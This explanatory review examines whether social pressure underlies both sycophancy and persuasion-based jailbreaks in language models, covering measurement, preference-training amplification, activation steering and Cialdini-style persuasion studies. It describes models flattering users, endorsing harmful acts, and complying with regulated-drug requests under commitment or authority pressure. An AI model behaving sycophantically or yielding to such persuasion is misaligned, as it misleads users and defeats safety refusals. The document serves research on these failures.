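# Social pressure as a possible common cause of sycophancy and jailbreaks in language models

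## What sycophancy, jailbreaks and social pressure are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes agree with a user who is mistaken or praise work that does not deserve it. Researchers call this sycophancy. The models also sometimes comply with a harmful request that they would refuse if the user asked plainly, and a prompt that gets them to do so is called a jailbreak. Social pressure from the user, such as praise, threats, claims of expertise or distressed pleas, can lead to either failure, so the two may have a common cause.

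### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test with three necessary conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief, a leading question or a claim of expertise; the model's answer moves toward that cue; and, as a result, the answer lacks a fact, caveat or correction that the user needed. Sympathy for someone's bad week is ordinary kindness if it meets only the first two conditions.

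Most research on sycophancy concerns agreement with a false belief. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models that openly side with a user's error on a checkable matter. Agreement can also be implicit. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic reply calls the science complex and still debated. The reply never endorses the claim but leaves the user thinking that the question is open.

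Capitulation is the narrower case in which a model gives a correct answer, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model drops the answer. Changing the answer is legitimate if the user offers a better argument or a missing fact. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours, and the experts rated capitulation the most clearly sycophantic.

Excessive praise can occur with or without agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, give the example of telling an engineer "Great work!" for solving a simple sum, which would be fair praise for a five-year-old. They found that the rate of excessive praise depends heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and in 0.3% of those on chemistry.

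The last form is endorsing bad conduct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a justifiably angry tenant who plans to open several accounts and wreck a landlord's ratings. The sycophantic reply treats this plan as sharing what happened. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and accounts of clear wrongdoing, and found that they protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than humans did. When given each side of a moral conflict in turn, the models told both parties they were not wrong in 48% of cases. This form of sycophancy is the closest to a jailbreak, because if the tenant went on to ask the model to write the fake reviews, it should refuse.

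### Refusal, jailbreaks and persuasion attacks

Developers train models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. Many jailbreaks get round this training with technical tricks, such as adding a string of characters found by a search algorithm or hiding the request in a long list of innocent ones. A persuasion attack uses social pressure instead. In a harmless example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot how much kinder it is than the staff, and this gets the chatbot to reveal a discount code it was instructed to keep secret.

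*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) cites a count of forty persuasion techniques and sorts them into families: logic and evidence, authority, emotion and favours, urgency, and coercion. Logic and evidence fits awkwardly under social pressure, because a model that accepts an invented statistic has been misled by a bad argument, which is a different mistake from giving in to an emotional appeal.

### Kinds of social pressure

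Social pressure, as the term is used here, is a cue about people and relationships that gives no good reason for the answer it pushes toward. In the examples below the user wants the model to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. (It is Canberra.)

| Kind of pressure | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Flattery | "You're the sharpest assistant I've used, so you'll see that it's Sydney." |
| Threat | "Say anything but Sydney and I'll cancel my subscription." |
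| Claimed authority | "I've taught geography for twenty years. It's Sydney." |
| Emotional appeal | "I've had an awful week. Please don't tell me I'm wrong about Sydney too." |
| Consensus | "Everyone in my class says Sydney." |
| Urgency | "The quiz closes in a minute, just confirm Sydney." |
| Returned favour | "I gave you five stars earlier. Back me up on Sydney." |
| Commitment | "You agreed it's the biggest city. Calling it the capital is one small step more." |
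| Persistence | "It's Sydney. I've told you three times now." |

Researchers classify types of social pressure differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues group expertise and consensus together, and also include leading questions, which apply pressure through their wording. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to sway one another, treats expertise and consensus separately and classifies threats as coercion rather than persuasion.

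The kinds of pressure also overlap in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write thousands of test messages, each meant to apply one assigned kind of pressure. Two other models then checked 210 of the messages without seeing the assignments. Both found the assigned kind in 75.7% of the messages, but they agreed that it was the dominant kind in only 23.3%. Both found hostility in only 20% of the messages that were supposed to contain it. If threats appear to work less well than flattery, the reason may therefore be only that the threats were weak.

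Appeals to authority and consensus are also hard to treat purely as pressure, because a real geography teacher's opinion is some evidence about geography. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) gives a formal way to separate the pressure in a prompt from the evidence in it.

### How researchers measure the two failures

Both measurements compare a clean prompt with a wrapped prompt, which is the same request plus a cue that should not change the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about 2 + 2. In the wrapped version, the user also says they like answer A, which is 5.

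The basic measure of sycophancy is the flip rate, the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong under social pressure. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly on clean prompts. The researcher then asks all 100 again, with each prompt now mentioning a teacher who is sure of one particular wrong option. If the model switches to the teacher's answer on 20 of the 80 questions it first got right, the flip rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

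The calculation excludes the 20 questions that the model first got wrong. Suppose that on 10 of them its second answer matches the teacher's, but on 6 of those 10 it had already picked that option before seeing the teacher's answer. Counting every match would give a "follow rate" of 30 out of 100, even though pressure didn't cause 6 of those matches.

The gap can be large in real data. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 questions, with and without a false claim from an invented expert. The share of answers that followed the expert ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model. GPT-4, an older system, followed the expert on 80% of the questions. In 54% of cases it switched from the right answer, and in another 17% it switched from a different wrong answer.

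A model can still change its answer for reasons other than sycophancy. In many tests the model answers first and the user then pushes back, and some researchers count any change of position as sycophancy. But a model with little confidence in its answer might change it at any nudge, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures conformity against the model's own uncertainty. *BASIL* (2025) makes the same point as the geography teacher example, that the change may be a rational update if the cue carries real evidence. One partial remedy is to count only questions the model can demonstrably answer correctly, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does in its study of how models represent agreement and praise internally.

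Praise and moral advice can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers rely on graders, which are usually language models. Vennemeyer and colleagues score the praise in a response, estimate how much the user's contribution deserved given who the user is, and count only the excess. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader for inappropriate agreement that matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 responses. In all 24 disagreements, the grader labeled the response sycophantic and the human majority did not, so the absolute rates it measures are probably somewhat too high.

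The basic measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model grants. Suppose a model grants 4 of 100 harmful requests on the clean prompts and 34 when each comes with a line of flattery. The flattery raises the attack success rate from 4% to 34%, an increase of 30 percentage points. A study that reported only the 34% would not show how many of those requests the model would have granted anyway. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) states such results as refusals. In this example, direct refusal is 96% and pressure refusal is 66%.

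The closest equivalent to the flip rate uses only the 96 requests that the model refused on the clean prompts. If it grants 31 of those under flattery, the rate is 31 out of 96, or 32%. (The model had also granted the other 3 of the 34 on the clean prompts.) This rate also depends on the grader. Irpan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each response was a refusal, not how good the answer was, so a useless answer could count as a successful attack.

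A model could score perfectly on both measures by never changing an answer and refusing anything that sounded dangerous. Careful studies check for this rigidity. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) also measures stubbornness, which means keeping an old answer when the text supplied with the question supports a new one. Irpan and colleagues recorded how often their models still answered harmless requests that look harmful.

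### Preference training, activation directions and steering

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Preference training comes later and shapes how the model answers people. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score. They train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will pick. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores 1 point higher, it is about 73%. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring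 answers become more likely. Nobody has to write down what a good answer is, because the reward model learns this from the raters' choices, which also reflect any quirks the raters have.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers, and each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) rewrites the list. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for sycophancy in that space, researchers average the activations recorded during sycophantic answers and subtract the average for independent answers to the same requests. The resulting activation direction points from independent toward sycophantic. Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes, or subtracting it. In symbols, h becomes h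 + αv, where h is the activations, v is the direction and α is the strength of the steering. If the answers change to match, the direction influences the behaviour rather than only correlating with it. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks activations into many features, and chose the feature that differed most across 1,400 pairs of sycophantic and independent answers. In the smallest of their three Qwen models, adding that feature's direction turned 87.7% of the initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it reversed 57.4% of the sycophantic ones.

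### Three meanings of "shared root"

The claim that sycophancy and jailbreaks have a shared root can mean three things, any of which can be true without the other two. The first is that the same part of a model's training produces both failures. The second is that the same internal mechanism, such as an activation direction or a chain of computation, operates both when the model gives in to a user on a factual question and when it grants a harmful request. The third is that both failures reflect one disposition, meaning that they rise and fall together across models or across versions of one model. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) treats sycophancy as a disposition of this sort, a statistical regularity in behaviour that implies nothing about an inner life.

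If raters like accommodating answers, preference training on their choices could make a model both too ready to agree and too ready to comply. The model might still store the two habits separately, so that steering one wouldn't affect the other. Its developer might then train away the first habit and overlook the second. In that case, the habits would share only their cause in training. Sycophancy itself shows a similar split. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference training is its primary cause, yet Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of factual pushback, and the least sycophantic on Cheng and colleagues' social benchmark.

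Sycophancy and jailbreaks could share a mechanism without sharing a cause. A model might learn from ordinary text an internal direction that represents "this person badly wants a yes". Preference training might link that direction to agreement, while refusal training with too few examples that include a sad story might let the same direction lead the model to comply with harmful requests. Both failures would then involve the same direction but result from separate faults in training. If only some developers fixed the refusal training, the rates of the two failures might not correlate across models.

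Finally, three models might have flip rates of 60%, 30% and 10% and attack success rates of 50%, 25% and 8%. By the definition above, this pattern counts as a single disposition. But the third developer may simply have put more effort into both problems, using separate data that had separate effects inside the model. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism in any case. Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy about equally well with two training methods, but in the model where they compared the two, one method kept the activations on clean and wrapped prompts close together while the other drove them further apart.

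There are four main views of how sycophancy and jailbreaks are related. One is that training on human ratings teaches models to please people, both by agreeing with false beliefs and by granting harmful requests. Another is that models learn from human writing how people yield to influence, and copy it. A third is that both failures happen because models cannot ignore cues that should not affect the answer. The fourth is that the failures are separate, because resisting flattery and recognising a harmful request are different tasks.

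## The view that training on human ratings teaches models to please

On this view, sycophancy and jailbreaks both begin with preference training, which rewards a model for giving answers that people like. People like to hear that they are right, so raters pick warm and agreeable answers somewhat more often than those answers deserve. The reward model learns from their choices and scores such answers too highly. Training the main model to score well then turns the raters' slight bias into a strong habit of going along with people. The habit is general, so the model will accept a user's wrong answer and will also give way when someone flatters it or pleads with it for something harmful.

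Each step could fail even if the ones before it hold. There is decent evidence that raters tend to favour agreement and that optimisation can amplify this tendency. It is much less clear whether this causes most sycophancy, and the step from sycophancy to jailbreaks is supported mainly by argument.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Developers usually limit how far the main model can move in pursuit of reward, by subtracting a penalty for leaving the starting model. For a given prompt, training then looks for the probabilities π over possible answers y that maximise

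E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for an answer, E is the average over answers drawn from π, and π₀ is the starting model. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the model move far from π₀.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

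π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and KL is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*. In other words, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales.

Now suppose a user states a false belief, and the possible answers either agree or correct it. They are equally good in other respects, but the reward model gives agreeing answers a bonus b. When we take the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers, Z cancels:

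odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(b/β)

With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. A model that agreed 10% of the time before training starts with odds of 1 to 9. Training raises the odds to 148 to 9, a 94% chance of agreeing. This requires only a mild bias in the raters. By the usual formula for rater choices, a bonus of 0.5 means that they pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A stronger penalty of β = 0.5 would weaken the effect, and the same bias would raise the model's chance of agreeing from 10% to only 23%.

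However, b is a net bonus, because raters also reward correct answers. If they value truth more than agreement, b is negative, and training reduces sycophancy as steeply as a positive b would increase it. With b = −0.5 and β = 0.1, sycophancy falls from 10% to below 0.1%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version in which rewards vary from answer to answer. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. It may not rise even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences against agreement can outweigh many weak ones for it. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

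They also tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Selecting for reward therefore reduced sycophancy on most of these prompts, but the minority where it increased sycophancy still matters. A version of the model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

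### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the raters' bias. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset released by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to predict from these labels which answer the rater had picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being picked.

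No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but even an effect that small could change a model's behavior substantially. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.24, which would raise a 10% rate of agreement to 55% if β = 0.1 and nothing pulled the other way.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that raters sometimes reward sycophancy by mistake. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall,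 but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, so the endorsements weren't flattering them, and they may have just failed to spot the errors. Training on such choices would teach a model to be convincing when wrong, rather than to please.

Requests for advice are a cleaner test of what raters like, because there is usually no fact to get wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, compared the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more hedging, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. The final version found that preferred answers were more sycophantic in four datasets, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences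 as small.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the largest audit, and its results are the hardest to reconcile with this view. They graded 41,783 interactions from three datasets for how far each answer validated the user. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more validating one and subtracted the share in which it was the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where users vote on answers to their own prompts) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (whose annotators came from five countries). Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. In Anthropic's data, for example, it was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim.

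The same researchers point out that preference training could produce sycophancy even if every individual rating was sound. Raters are right to reward agreement with correct claims. But if users are mostly right in the training data, agreement and reward go together, and a model may learn to agree with users in general instead of only when they are right.

The datasets differ most when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the case where validation is least appropriate. There, validating answers had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, where crowd-workers rate as if they had written the requests, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. This roughly fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake.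 However, the three datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the conjecture is correct.

### People who use the agreeable model

A rater reading a stranger's conversations has little at stake compared with someone asking about their own quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied the second group in three experiments with 2,405 participants (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns.

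Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that compared chatbots directly, without varying whether the reply seemed to come from a human, they also trusted the sycophantic one more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. But it left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants judged the two kinds of chatbot equally objective. A developer that trains on such ratings would reward sycophancy even though no user asked for it.

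The same paper measured how common this behaviour already is. The 11 models it tested affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. It also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the responses that took a clear side. But most responses took no clear side (the median model gave only 1,432 that did), so the models openly endorsed the act in closer to one case in ten.

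We can't infer the cause of sycophancy from its prevalence, because the models had been through every stage of training. A change in one model's training would be more informative. One such change came in an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after a public outcry over its sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that the update had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. The amplification argument would predict this effect, but the explanation is a developer's diagnosis of a single release, not a controlled comparison.

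Developers use language models as well as human raters to judge answers, and these models could also be a source of the bonus. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions to a judge could have this effect. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write a scoring guide for each. The request never mentioned sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with these guides and some with guides that favoured the opposite values.

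After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of responses and the second in 36.9%. The gap had grown steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end, when it was in the same direction for all 20 values. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. This is amplification, but on a modest scale. The formula above gives the result of ideal optimisation, and real training runs may stop far short of it.

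### When in training does sycophancy appear?

If ratings are the main cause, sycophancy should be low before preference training and rise during it. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with their base versions, which have had no training as assistants. They asked both versions multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, and counted how often each switched from the right answer to the one the cue favoured.

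In four of the five, the tuned version switched far more often than the base version. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. The counts were 62 and about 5,220 for Gemma 2, 95 and 5,630 for Mistral, and 280 and 7,150 for OLMo 2. Only in Qwen 2.5 did the base version switch more often, 5,580 times compared with 3,680 for the tuned version. Qwen's developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its base training data and to write some of it. That may explain the result, but the comparison can't test it.

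This is weaker support for the view than it looks, for two reasons. First, only one of the seven kinds of cue was a user's suggestion. The others included distracting facts, misleading worked examples and a fake earlier reply by the assistant, and it is hard to see how a tendency to please people would explain a weakness for all of them. Second, and more importantly, "tuned" covers several stages of training. Developers normally put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, before preference training. Comparing a base model with a finished one can't show which stage caused the weakness.

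In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared training stages using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. They used SycEval to test how the models responded to factual pushback, ELEPHANT to test their advice, and a third test to measure agreement with users' opinions. The figures below are sycophancy scores in percent.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final |
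|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
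| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the advice test, nearly all of the rise came by the end of fine-tuning on examples. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came in a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify, so human preferences played no direct part in it. Sharma and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023, when they found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning but that sycophancy was already present when it began.

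The base models' scores on factual pushback seem to contradict the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose base models almost never gave way, but the tests are quite different. Gupta and colleagues slipped a cue into the prompt and read off a single letter. SycEval challenges the model's answer over several rounds, with rebuttals that escalate to claims of authority and citations. A base model may continue such an exchange with a concession because many written arguments go that way, which would have nothing to do with ratings. On opinions and advice, which Gupta and colleagues didn't test, Yang and colleagues also found the finished models more sycophantic than their base versions, though preference training wasn't the main reason.

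Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data by measuring how strongly each dataset activated a sycophancy direction inside the models. The example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. In all three cases, the four highest-scoring datasets were collections of example answers. The top ones tended to feature named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

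Defenders of the view can reply that much of the example data comes from larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training, so the raters' bias could reach the small models through that data. Yang and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related route, in which a model picks up a teacher model's sycophancy from preference pairs that have nothing to do with agreement. Yang and colleagues' models are also small, and they learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, whereas the GPT-4o explanation and Shapira and colleagues' tests apply to models optimised against a separate reward model.

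However, in the models where anyone can check each training stage, most of the sycophancy comes from stages other than preference training. This seriously weakens the simple view that ratings teach models to please. A looser claim remains plausible, that developers train models on answers meant to please and that ratings are one of several sources of this.

### From pleasing to jailbreaks

Even if ratings did make models sycophantic, jailbreaks would need a further explanation, because the same training also teaches refusal. The reward model for Claude 2, for example, combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. These goals conflict when a user makes a harmful request, and proponents of this view would still need to explain why a model refuses the plain request but complies when the user adds a sad story.

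The amplification formula suggests that a modest change in the reward could turn a reliable refusal into probable compliance. Suppose that before training, a model grants a certain harmful request half the time. The reward model gives 0.6 points for refusing and 0.2 for pleasing the user by complying, so complying scores 0.4 points lower. With β = 0.1, training cuts the compliance rate to about 2%. Now suppose the user says they are desperate, which makes a refusal look cold. If this raises the reward for pleasing the user to 0.7, complying scores 0.1 points higher than refusing, and the compliance rate after training is 73%. The reward for refusing might also shrink under pressure if the training data contained few harmful requests with pleas or flattery, since the reward model would then have to extrapolate.

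These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If refusing earned 2 points, an extra half point for kindness would make no noticeable difference. So the view holds only if real reward models favour refusal by a small margin and social pressure shrinks that margin. Shapira and colleagues' results offer weak evidence for the second condition. Reward models favoured agreement on slightly more prompts when the user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong one, but the questions were factual. Researchers could test the view directly by having reward models score a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request, with and without social pressure.

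The models' endorsement of harmful acts in the *Science* study is closer to a jailbreak but still isn't one. Telling someone that a forged signature is understandable is a smaller step than producing the forgery, and refusal training may cover only the forgery. Making a model more sycophantic also doesn't seem to make it broadly misaligned. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on sycophantic answers raised measures of misalignment by less than 5 percentage points.

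A decisive experiment would remove the agreement bonus from preference training and measure the effect on persuasion attacks. Shapira and colleagues have worked out the smallest correction that would remove the bonus. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and in the simple case above the penalty is exactly b. They have not yet trained a model with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the ratings but did not train a model on them, and Yang and colleagues tracked sycophancy but did not test refusals.

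The correction would suit this purpose because it does not target harmful requests. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and give both the same harmful requests, asked plainly and under social pressure. If the corrected copy refused more often under pressure but no more often when asked plainly, a general habit of pleasing would be a good explanation. If it became less sycophantic but was just as easy to persuade, the reward for agreeing with false beliefs would not explain why persuasion attacks work.

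## The view that models copy how people yield to influence

A model may learn to yield to social pressure before anyone has rated its answers. Human writing is full of people who do what a doctor recommends, return a favour or keep a promise that no longer suits them. A model that learns to continue such text learns how these exchanges usually end, so when a user cites an expert or mentions a favour, it may respond as the people in the text did. On this view, persuasion attacks work on models for much the same reason persuasion works on people. Sycophancy could have the same source, since people also defer to confident experts and go along with majorities on questions of fact.

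The view comes mainly from researchers at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, working with Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his seven principles of persuasion. They call the behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models act as if they had human motives, whether or not they have feelings.

### How a habit in text could weaken refusals

In the first stage of training, a model learns to give each possible continuation a probability close to its frequency in its training text. Suppose people in that text agree to a certain kind of request half the time, but 70% of the time if the person asking has just done them a favour. The favour then multiplies the odds of agreement by 7/3, or about 2.3, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce this increase.

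Later training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It might cut compliance with a plain request to 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If training cuts the odds by the same factor whether or not the user mentions a favour, mentioning one still multiplies the odds by 2.3, which raises compliance to 11%. The same multiplier has a larger effect when the model is as likely to comply as to refuse, raising compliance from 50% to 70%. To remove the favour's effect, developers would have to include favours in the refusal examples.

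These figures are only an illustration. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, make a looser argument of this kind for each of the seven principles. For example, praise often comes before a successful request for help, and credentials come before words like "should" and "must". But the researchers describe these patterns as likely and don't measure how often they occur. Human writing also contains many flatterers and swindlers who fail, so it isn't obvious which response a model would learn.

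### The 2025 study

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues had already reworded harmful requests using persuasion techniques from social science and got past the safeguards of leading models of the time. To test whether each of Cialdini's principles had its own effect, the Wharton group paired every persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone.

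The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. In the authority version of the insult request, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control version, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. Citing the famous developer raised compliance from 32% to 72%. In the commitment version, the user first asked the model to call them a bozo, which it did, and then asked it to call them a jerk. This raised compliance from 19% to 100%. Across 28,000 conversations, the persuasion principles raised average compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

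The incidental context in the control prompts could change compliance as much as any persuasion principle did. When the researchers asked about lidocaine with no surrounding text, the model complied in 0.7% of conversations. When they used the control text for liking, which doesn't flatter the model, it complied in 99.9%, so flattery had almost no room to increase compliance, and it didn't. The bare insult request succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 90% when the user said that only 8% of other models had agreed. If the model were following the majority, that figure should have made it less likely to comply. The same prompt also said that the request was for a study and that the user didn't mind, which probably mattered more.

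The effect was also smaller in further tests. With three other insults and two other drugs, compliance rose by an average of 28 percentage points. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised average compliance from 23% to 33%, but these averages exclude 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. The model always complied with the control prompt in 12 of these, and never complied, with or without persuasion, in the other 10. Excluding those 10 made persuasion look more effective than it was.

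### The 2026 study

In May 2026, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues published the group's main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, in *PNAS*. They tested three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. None was its developer's most capable model, but all were much newer than GPT-4o mini.

Every request was for help in making a regulated substance. The researchers started from US government lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, grouped the substances by type and ran a pilot on each. They then drew one substance from each of six groups, considering only those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. For each principle they wrote one persuasive prompt and one matched control. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types 500 times,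 for a total of 126,000 conversations.

Newer models often give part of an answer, so the study used a three-level scale. A refusal counted as no compliance. Naming the ingredients but withholding details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and a substantive method with such details counted as full compliance. A language model graded the responses, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human check covered 70 conversations.

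Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The last two columns of the table are calculations from the published rates.

| Principle | Idea behind it | Control | Treatment | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to experts | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Commitment | People act in line with what they have already done | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
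| Liking | People help those who praise or resemble them | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | People value what may soon run out | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Social proof | People do what others do | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Unity | People favour their own group | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Such a consistent result is hard to attribute to one company's training. Reciprocity and liking, which includes praise, had the smallest effects. Commitment accounts for about a third of the average rise, and without it the average would be 12 points instead of 16.

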